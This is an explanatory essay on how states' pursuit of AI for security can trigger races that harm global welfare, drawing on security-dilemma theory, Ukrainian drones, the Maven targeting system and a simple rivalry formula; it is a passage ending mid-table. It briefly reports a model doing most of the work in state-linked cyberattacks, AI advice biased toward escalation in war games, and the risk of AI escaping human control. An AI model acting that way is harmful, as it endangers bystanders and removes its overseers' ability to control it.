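# AI for National Security and Global Welfare: How Each State's Winning Strategy Can Fuel a Technology Race

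## What is the conflict between national security and global welfare?

Artificial intelligence can make a country safer, richer or better armed than its rivals, which is partly why governments fund it. But an AI advance that helps one state may leave the world as a whole no better off, or worse off. Rival states may then respond with advances of their own, which can lead to a race that continues after the first state has lost its advantage.

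The same pattern appears in a British army memo of 1903. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Nicholson favoured building. The American political scientist Robert Jervis quoted the memo in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and pointed out that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built anything.

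### Relative gains, absolute gains and costs to others

A relative gain improves a state's position compared with its rivals. Software that tracks foreign submarines is one example, since its value shrinks once a rival makes its submarines harder to detect. An absolute gain leaves a state better off whatever its rivals have. A model that catches tumours earlier provides this kind of gain, because patients benefit even if every hospital abroad has a better model.

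*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts the relative part into one line. In that model, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the security of state $i$ facing a rival $j$ is

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

where $m$ stands for AI capability and $\psi$, the "rivalry coefficient", for how much each unit of the rival's capability hurts. Suppose both states add 10 units. With $\psi$ at 0.5, each ends up 5 better off. With $\psi$ at 1, neither has moved. With $\psi$ at 1.5, both are 5 worse off after all that effort. Yet a state that stands still while its rival adds 10 loses $10\psi$, which is worse than matching the rival in every one of these cases. That is Nicholson's railway again. Treating capability as a single number is crude, of course, and the formula leaves out everybody except the two rivals.

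Global welfare is the combined well-being of people in all countries, including those outside the rivalry and those not yet born. If one fishing village on a lake buys a better net, it eats well, but the welfare of the whole lake depends on every village's catch and on the fish left for the next generation. Similarly, judging a ban on chip sales by global welfare means counting its effects on a student in a third country who now pays more for computing, as well as on the two governments in dispute.

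An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. If a country skips tests on an AI model to release it sooner, and the model helps somebody design a pathogen, the infection will spread to countries that the decision didn't take into account. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a published method for making models safer helps laboratories everywhere. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that American efforts to slow China's AI companies have also affected supply chains and countries around the world. He calls these effects increasingly negative but says their size is unknown.

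### The security dilemma, from the atom bomb to AI

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. Parents who don't want to hurt anyone can create a similar problem when they buy cars. One parent buys a heavier car to protect the children, the heavier car does more damage to whatever it hits, and other parents start buying heavier cars.

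The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), with the new atomic standoff in mind. He thought the problem was as old as human society. Groups living side by side under no higher authority fear attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts what Herz called the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation."

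Jervis asked why measures that make one party safer threaten others much less often within a country than between countries. A person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming the neighbors. Britain could not protect its shipping so harmlessly, because a fleet large enough to keep shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. AI poses the same problem, since a system that searches a country's own networks for weaknesses so that engineers can repair them can also search a rival's networks.

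A technology race is a contest in which states speed up development mainly because their rivals are developing the same technology. A state that would build AI at the same pace if every rival stopped is not racing. Two newspapers chasing the same story are in a similar contest, since each prints sooner, and with less checking, than its editor would choose if the other paper dropped the story. Chip policy is a closer example. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that in 2022 the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and tightened its limits on chip sales to China, while the Chinese state was investing heavily in its own production. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American controls and China's response as a snowball effect. However, both governments also had commercial reasons to want chip factories, so the spending alone does not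 prove a race.

Talk of an AI arms race spread after 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre argued that the arms-race story misjudged the risks of AI and added new ones. More recently, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies Herz's idea to AI far more capable than people. It points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same balance of power and reach opposite conclusions. It also warns that people could lose control of the AI itself, a danger the older theory did not include.

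### Why nobody can enforce restraint

Inside a country, a government can stop this kind of contest. If two carmakers must pass the same crash test, neither loses sales to the other by making its cars safe. No body above states can do the same for them. Jervis saw this as the root of the problem, because without an institution to make and enforce international law, cooperation that would benefit a state if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. States know this, so they can end up in a situation none of them wanted, even when all would be content to leave things as they are. Rendall and colleagues likewise note that AI regulation can sometimes stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, but is hard to apply beyond the sovereign state.

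States can and still do sign treaties, but someone has to check that the others are complying, and AI makes this unusually difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Military and civilian uses of AI often run on functionally identical systems. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a state's military and economic secrets, which few governments would show to a rival.

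Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a president's sincere promise of restraint may be worthless after the next election. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI risks that his predecessor had signed. A foreign government deciding how far to trust an American commitment would have reason to remember this, even though the order was domestic and not a promise to Beijing.

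### Why governments favour the short term

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the danger of losing to a rival immediate and the danger of losing control of a technology prospective. It identifies the second danger with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A leader's limited term of office makes this difference in timing matter more. Suppose racing carries a 1 percent risk of disaster each year. The total risk would be about 4 percent over a four-year term and roughly 40 percent over fifty years, so nearly all of it would fall after the leader had left office. The same leader will have to answer for a rival's lead at the next election.

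Leaders also answer to their own citizens, not to foreigners or future generations, who cannot vote. Favoring citizens can be justified, since protecting them is the first thing most people expect of a government, and a state that falls under a rival's power may be unable to protect anyone, including future generations. But it also biases leaders toward national security, because the benefits go almost entirely to their own citizens, while shared harms fall partly on people they can ignore without political consequences.

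Much of the evidence about what a rival is building is classified, so voters have trouble judging whether an alarm is justified. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy and therefore weaken public debate about the risks. They also cite earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated the foreign threat. They suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen one.

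The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that talk of a race appeals to politicians because it is a simple story, and to technology companies because it helps free them from oversight. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. Abiri also claims that dropping safeguards damages security, soon through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody can control. If he is right about the near term, short-sightedness cannot fully explain why governments drop safeguards, because a short-sighted government that understood its position would keep them. Lobbying, or an honest mistake about what brings security, would have to explain the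 rest.

### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" covers at least three contests, which pose different problems for global welfare. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes Washington as treating AI like a contest with one finish line and one winner.

One contest between states is over military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, faster decisions, and autonomous weapons. The term "arms race" fits best here, because a state's gains depend largely on being ahead of its rivals. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses besides weapons, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

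The economic and industrial contest is much bigger and much less like a race. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that there is room for several winners here, since value grows as more people use the technology. One country's productivity gains mostly don't come at another's expense. But market share is relative, and some officials measure success by it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that if 80 percent of the world used American technology, that would be winning.

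The third contest is over who first develops superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers believe the first state to do so could dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atom bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. If the first state did gain such dominance, coming second would be a catastrophe, and it would be very hard to persuade states to hold back. Many people doubt that one state would gain so large an advantage. A commentary from the Lowy Institute predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow American ones closely, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb.

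Confusing the contests has practical effects. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that Sacks invoked the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Washington also restricts chip sales to China in order to stay ahead. The two policies can coexist, but the first pursues customers and the second a lead at the frontier, so a good argument for one does not support the other. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the field more finely, into five races. The fifth, a "race to the bottom" on safety, has no prize and is better seen as something the other contests can cause.

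Companies are also racing each other. Niall Ferguson, in a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and the other between the two superpowers. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) warns against projecting the corporate race onto nations, partly because doing so makes every other country's interest in AI look like choosing sides.

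Economic and military competition still affect each other even when they are treated separately. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than any specific weapon. Factories full of robots are an absolute gain today, but they may be a military advantage in ten years, and a nervous rival will treat them as one now.

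### When the conflict does not arise

The claim is conditional, and it fails in some important cases because some national gains help everyone. A state that develops a better medical AI model for its own hospitals and lets others use it raises global welfare while serving itself. Even open rivalry can have benefits. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union with landmark achievements and with helping to bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, though it says the contest also heightened tensions.

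Not every rivalry becomes a race. Jervis asked why we are not all dead, and part of his answer was that states are hard to destroy. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, which gives the rival less to fear. Rendall and colleagues regard a race to superintelligence as a danger to human survival, but they think it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are already in one.

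Researchers disagree about whether racing makes the world less stable. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. If the pressure to win also makes governments hide what they are doing, Kreps's faster race would carry the risks of speed without the transparency that was supposed to justify them.

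## What does AI add to one country's security, and what does it cost everyone else?

Racing to develop AI makes sense only if it gives a state a worthwhile advantage, and in several areas it already does. Armed forces use AI to steer drones, choose targets, read intercepted messages, break into networks, defend their own, conduct surveillance and move supplies. The harm to a rival ranges from none to severe depending on the use, and countries outside the rivalry can be harmed too.

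### Drones that steer themselves

The clearest figures come from Ukraine, where both armies fly small explosive drones by video link. Most of them miss, because jamming cuts the link or the pilot lacks skill. Ukrainian firms now sell a module that locks onto the target and flies the last stretch without the pilot.

In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that the autonomous navigation these modules provide raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, and one firm's module costs $50 to $100. Suppose a drone without a module costs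 $500 and hits 15 percent of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75 percent reduces the cost per hit to $800.

Bondar's hit rates rest on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell. *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, describes a later, more controlled test in September 2026. Seven firms each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit at least twice. A drone with a 15 percent hit rate would score at least two hits in three attempts only about 6 percent of the time, and a drone with a 75 percent hit rate about 84 percent of the time, so the result fits Bondar's higher figure. However, the drones did not face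 enemy fire, as they would in combat.

Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones is growing from a low base. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and its forces bought only 10,000 with AI enhancements. The organisers of the September test say AI-guided hits have risen tenfold since January 2026. The drones are also doing more by themselves. Bondar found in 2025 that they typically needed help to find, select and attack targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the military targets they found there.

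Most of this is a pure loss for Russia. One analyst told the BBC that the strikes were pushing Russian supplies and support farther from the front. Jamming is also much less useful against a drone that no longer needs a signal.

Russia has also improved its weapons, including jet-powered attack drones. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reported President Zelenskyy's claim that Russian internal documents show $12 billion of planned spending on jet drones and similar weapons for 2027. Zelenskyy wants foreign help with air defence, so he has reason to stress the threat, but Ukraine's interception rate could explain such a plan. If Ukraine stops 55 percent of the drones, Russia must launch about 2.2 times as many to get the same number through as it would without interception. Ukraine then needs more interceptors, and both countries spend more for much the same result.

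### Faster target lists

The American military's main AI targeting system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage. The software company Palantir took over after Google withdrew (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Palantir's platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, marks possible targets on a screen and proposes a weapon for each. About 20 people in one army corps reportedly use it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war.

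Maven has also spread quickly inside the military. Tom's Hardware put its active users at more than 20,000 in March 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the figure at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

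Language models have made Maven faster still. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. She also says people are losing the ability to check its work. One artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

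Identifying targets faster produces more mistakes unless accuracy also improves. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives a false-positive rate of 10 percent for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza. At that rate, 1,000 targets a day would include 100 mistakes and 5,000 would include 500. Maven's own rate may be higher or lower.

Maven's largest known test came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reported about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in six days. It said Maven supplied options and people made the final decisions. The strikes killed more than 1,000 people, including children at a girls' school in Minab. These totals don't separate the strikes Maven proposed from the rest, so they don't show how many deaths to attribute to AI. They also don't show whether the United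 States became safer, since hitting more targets is only useful if it changes what an enemy can or will do.

Third countries had been affected long before. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, after its developers trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the system arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

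This counts against the claim that AI targeting automatically spares civilians, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven remains secret, and the US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software found the vehicle as intended, and people died because nobody worked out who was inside.

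### Intelligence, surveillance and supplies

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages and military group chats. Its founder, who sells the product, says it replaces 99 percent of the human work, and CSIS repeats his figure. Russia loses some secrecy, but it can regain part of it by encrypting more messages or talking less.

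Better intelligence for one country can also benefit its rival. A government that can see that its rival's troops are on exercise has less reason to put its own forces on alert. In a RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that highly capable AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Accurate predictions help both sides, but if predictions are wrong and look precise, leaders may act on a false alarm with more confidence than before.

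Surveillance also varies in how it affects other countries. Ukraine's Zvook system uses AI to recognise drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and warns commanders within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500, and the network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres. Because the network has no weapons, it harms Russia only if Russia attacks.

Surveillance software that can follow one car through hours of drone footage can also follow a protester's car, and a government that buys it for its borders may use it in its cities. Much of the harm then falls on that government's own citizens, or on people in countries that import the system, and is not counted in comparisons of power between states.

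The evidence for logistics is the weakest. Republic World reports that Maven gives commanders a live view of their supply chains and helps them plan for different scenarios, but it gives no measured savings. An army benefits from wasting less fuel regardless of what its rivals have. It may also reach a border sooner, which would concern its neighbours. Companies and aid agencies can use similar software to move food and medicine, so this is one of the military uses most likely to help civilians.

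### Breaking into networks and repairing them

AI can make cyberattacks cheaper by doing work that used to require skilled people. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Miles Brundage, also in the RAND collection, forecast that by 2027 AI could do most economically valuable computer-based work and would dramatically lower the barriers to cyberwarfare.

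An attacker who steals information harms the victim, and sometimes the damage spreads to others. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which predates today's AI, shows how. The US National Security Agency had reportedly found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it. Attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea then used it in a program that spread to about 150 countries. The program forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments, although they had no part in any dispute between the United States and North Korea.

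Defence can also protect people in other countries if the defender shares the software flaws it finds so that they can be repaired. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted. A hospital in Shanghai and a bank in Chicago may run the same open-source program, and both are safer when its maintainers publish a repair, even if an American agency paid for the search.

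A state that keeps the same flaw secret can use it to spy on others, as the NSA reportedly did, but this leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. So the same AI system can benefit nearly everyone or produce a weapon against them, depending on whether its owner publishes the flaws it finds.

Even publishing a software patch leaves some people worse off. Spies, possibly including the government's own, lose a way in. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone slow to install it. Microsoft had published a patch two months before the WannaCry attack, but many of the victims had not installed it.

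### Adding the two sides together

The formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes it possible to add these effects up. With $m$ for capability and $\psi$ for the rivalry coefficient, as before, the security of states A and B is

$$U_A = m_A - \psi m_B \qquad\qquad U_B = m_B - \psi m_A$$

Adding the two equations gives

$$U_A + U_B = (1-\psi)(m_A + m_B)$$

Each unit of capability that either state adds therefore changes their combined security by $1-\psi$. If $\psi$ is 0.4, a unit raises the total by 0.6. If $\psi$ is 1, the total stays the same, because one state loses exactly what the other gains. If $\psi$ is above 1, every advance lowers the total. But each unit A adds raises A's own security by one unit, whatever the value of $\psi$, so when $\psi$ is above 1, A can keep increasing its own security while reducing the combined total.

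The paper uses one coefficient, $\psi$, for all of AI and assumes it is positive. The uses above suggest that $\psi$ varies by use and can be negative, when a state's advance also makes its rival safer. The following values are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Use of AI | Likely $\psi$ | Effect on third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Strike drones and targeting | About 1, or higher | Civilians suffer errors and the methods spread |
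| Offensive cyber | About 1, or higher | Tools can leak and hit bystanders |
| Intelligence analysis | From below 0 to about 1 | Fewer false alarms if it is accurate, more if it is not |
| Air-raid warning | Near 0 unless the rival means to attack | Little |
| Surveillance of people | Depends on who is watched | Loss of privacy where governments import it |
| Logistics | Between 0 and 1 | Better civilian supply chains |
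| Defence of a state's own networks | Near 0, apart from lost spying | Little |
| Published repairs to shared software | Below 0 | Nearly everyone gains |

If $\psi$ for a published repair were −0.8, each unit would add 1.8 to the combined security of the two states. A government that cared about both its own safety and global welfare would invest first in the options at the bottom of the table, but it can't invest only in those if its rival is investing in the ones at the top.

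The sum also makes no moral distinction between a loss to an aggressor and a loss to its victim. When a Ukrainian drone destroys a lorry carrying shells to the front, Russia loses some ability to continue an invasion, and few people outside Russia would want that loss to cancel Ukraine's gain. An advance with $\psi = 1$ can still improve the world if it helps the right side, but it is hard to agree on which side that is because nearly every government believes it is the right one.

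### A worked example

Among other things, the formula leaves out the price. Suppose A builds a system that costs 3, in arbitrary units, and that adds 10 to A's security and takes 10 from B's. A is 7 better off and B is 10 worse off, so together they lose 3, the price of the system.

B then builds the same system. Each state gains 10 from its own system, loses 10 to the other's and pays 3, so each ends at −3. If having two rushed systems in service also creates a risk of accidents that lowers each state's total by another 2, both end at −5.

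| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | +7 | −10 | −3 |
| Both build | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Both build, with accident risk | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| The same, with civilian benefits of 6 each | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Both states lose unless the work also brings each of them civilian benefits worth more than 5, which could come from better medical software or safer aircraft. Only benefits that they would not have had without the arms programme count.

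The figure of 5 depends on $\psi$. If A's system took only 5 from B ($\psi = 0.5$), each state would end at 0 after subtracting accident losses, and any civilian benefit would give both a net gain. If it took 15, each would need civilian benefits of more than 10.

Third countries can also change the answer. If twenty countries built nothing but were close enough to suffer from accidents, and each lost 0.5, together they would lose 10, as much as A and B lose combined. Any civilian benefits that reached them would be subtracted from that loss. A and B have little reason to include these losses or benefits in their budgets.

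### Money and talent that go elsewhere

A cost of 3 is hard to measure in practice. The American defence budget for 2026 included its first separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, $9.4 billion of that was for unmanned aircraft, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $1.2 billion for supporting software. The line was only about 1.3 percent of a $1.01 trillion defence budget, but a rival that matches it pays as well, and the spending recurs every year as equipment ages. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, says that the pursuit of AI weapons is contributing to record military spending.

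When a country puts money and people into AI for national security, the world loses whatever they would otherwise have produced. That loss is small if the alternative was another kind of missile, but could be large if it was civilian research. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that civilian research funded by the US government since the Second World War has had an average return of 140 to 210 percent, and concludes that the government spends far too little on it.

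Skilled people may be harder to replace than money. A legislature can approve a larger budget quickly, but it takes years to train someone who can tell whether a targeting model is reliable. While that person works on weapons, they can't check diagnostic models for a hospital. The loss to civilian work is smaller when both jobs need the same research, and larger when secrecy stops the military researcher from publishing.

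### Weapons that spread and wars that start by mistake

When a state spends heavily on an AI weapon, others may be able to copy it cheaply. Ukraine built its drone software by retraining publicly available models on footage from the front. This helped Ukraine defend itself, but a militia or criminal gang could use the same method. They would lack Ukraine's footage, but they might still be able to get the model and a cheap module.

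In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the main danger from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups develop biological, chemical and radiological weapons. He also expects it to make it easier to run campaigns meant to undermine whole societies. Great powers can threaten each other with retaliation, but it is much harder to threaten a group that has no territory or that nobody has identified.

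AI weapons could also cause a clash that nobody ordered. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that must fly 200 kilometres on its own. A system error on the way could endanger civilians or the drone's own side. If this happened along a tense border in peacetime, the other government might mistake it for the start of an attack.

AI systems that advise commanders carry a related risk. Quaranto cites a study of military war games in which AI-supported decisions were biased towards aggressive escalation. War games leave out much of what makes real leaders hesitate, so we can't use the result to predict what a president would do. But it is still a reason not to give people less time to disagree with the software.

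### When force gets cheaper

In April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. The Russian soldiers there surrendered. Ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. In an earlier operation of the same kind, however, people had steered the robots remotely. Capturing positions without infantry seems clearly good for a country defending itself with too few soldiers.

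The effect is less welcome when a government can choose whether to fight. Soldiers' deaths are one of the strongest political limits on war, since the families vote and speak to journalists. If machines replace the soldiers, the government may find it easier to approve a doubtful operation. The people living where the operation takes place still face the same danger, and they have no vote in the country that sends the machines.

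Cheaper and more accurate weapons could reduce harm by replacing cruder ones, if the number of attacks stayed the same. A drone that hits at the first attempt leaves fewer stray explosives than eight drones that miss, and a commander who can hit one vehicle may not need to shell a village. But armies tend to attack more targets when each attack costs less, and there is no sign in the record from Somalia that better targeting made up for the additional attacks.

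### What deterrence adds

The main argument for building these systems anyway is deterrence. If a possible attacker believes that AI would make its invasion fail, it may not invade. That would benefit the intended victim, the attacker's own soldiers, and the countries that would have received refugees or lost trade.

The worked example left out this benefit, which can be large enough to reverse its result. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war that would leave A and B each worse off by 100. If both states' new systems reduce that chance to 4 percent, each state gains 6 on average, which more than offsets the loss of 5. If the systems instead raise the chance to 16 percent, through accidents or a temptation to strike early, each state loses another 6 on average and ends at −11.

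Whether AI makes war less likely depends partly on whether it favours attackers or defenders. Zvook stations and interceptor drones make attacks harder. Long-range drones can do the same by cutting an invader's supply lines, but an invader can buy them too. Deterrence also requires a potential attacker to know roughly what it would face, but governments like to keep their best AI secret.

AI may add less security against a nuclear power than its supporters hope. Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike nor a perfect defence against them. The task is extremely complex, nobody can rehearse it in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect key systems from outside networks. If he is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed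 rival. The lead would then add less security than its cost suggests, and the rival would have less to fear from it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless might attack while it still can. An AI system's deterrent value therefore depends on persuading the other side that the system can stop an attack but would not let its owner launch one safely.

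### Civilian benefits from defence research

Defence research has sometimes produced civilian benefits worth far more than it cost. The internet and satellite navigation both began in American defence programmes. But these famous successes don't show what an average programme achieves. Sceptics also have two good objections, which VoxEU's *How government spending defence research benefits private sector* explains: secrecy keeps results from civilian firms, and military projects might displace research that companies would have done anyway.

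Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested the second objection with data on industries in mostly rich OECD countries and on firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on a particular industry's prospects.

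Moretti and colleagues found that defence research encouraged private research instead of displacing it. Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK* summarises their estimate that a 10 percent increase in public defence R&D goes with a 5 percent rise in private investment, on average. If the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in roughly $10 million more from the companies. The study also found gains in productivity, and signs that public research in one country encouraged private research in the same industry abroad. The effect abroad matters most for global welfare because it reaches people whose governments did not pay for the research.

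Their estimate has limits. More research spending may not produce more useful results, because part of any increase can go on higher salaries for the same researchers. Comparing industries can also miss the engineers whom a defence project draws away from the rest of the economy. The data come mostly from rich countries before the current wave of AI.

Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the American economy as a whole from 1948 to 2021. They found that extra civilian research funding raised business productivity after 8 to 15 years, while extra defence research funding did not clearly raise it within 15 years. Companies did increase their own research after a rise in defence funding, much as Moretti and colleagues would predict, but the increase later reversed.

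They suggest two reasons. Military research is often secret, and more of the money goes to developing and improving products than to basic science. Their estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule out an effect, and they acknowledge that the benefits may take longer to appear. Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, however, found that American military spending raised output and productivity in the long run. They attribute the gain to the larger share of public spending that went to research, so their finding supports spending on research as much as spending on defence.

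A government that wanted only the civilian benefits would have little reason to pursue them through the military. The case for military spending is stronger if the government needs the weapons anyway, because the civilian spillovers then offset part of the expense. That offset may be smaller for AI than it was for the internet, because much of the technology now moves from civilian to military use. Ukraine's drones use models that were already public, and the American military added a commercial chatbot to Maven.

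## How does one country's gain set off a race?

A race can start even when neither side wants one. Suppose country A trains an AI system to find weaknesses in its own power grid. Country B learns of the system but doesn't know what A intends, and the same software could find weaknesses in B's grid. Even if A's leaders are peaceful, their successors may not be, so B plans for the worst and builds its own system. Because A knows it only wanted to protect itself, it sees no innocent reason for B's response and takes it as proof of hostility. A then expands its system, which reinforces B's fears.

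B's choice can be reasonable even if B thinks A is probably harmless. Say B sees a 20 percent chance of an attack, would lose 100 if attacked unprepared, and could fully protect itself by spending 5. Doing nothing means losing 20 on average, so B prepares, as it would at any chance above 5 percent. But this calculation leaves out A's reaction. If A responds in a way that makes B lose another 20, B loses 25 in total by preparing, which is more than the 20 it would lose on average by waiting. Jervis argued that leaders who don't understand the security dilemma count only the money they spend on arms, and think they can "play it safe" by buying more whenever they are in doubt.

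He also quotes a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which two senior officials misread a rival in this way. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, saying that any country that felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". On that reasoning, Moscow could not object without incriminating itself. American views later changed. By the 1970s, 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive, whereas less than twenty years earlier officers had disagreed only about whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

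A state also reacts more strongly when it thinks it has more to lose. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country could fall behind the Soviet Union for a while and still be safe. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Much of today's disagreement about superintelligence is likewise about whether a country could survive coming second.

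### The four cases

Jervis thought that the strength of the dilemma depended largely on two things, one of which is whether attacking is easier than defending. He suggested testing this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If 60 cents is enough, each response is smaller than the move that prompted it, and the build-up dies away. It also matters whether striking first brings an advantage, because if it does, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government planned.

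The other is whether outsiders can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A submarine's missiles, for example, can destroy cities in retaliation but are little use for finding and sinking another submarine. Each side can therefore build as many missile submarines as it likes without endangering the other's. Hunting for submarines takes different equipment, and a state that doesn't buy it shows that it has no plan to disarm its rival.

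Together these give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
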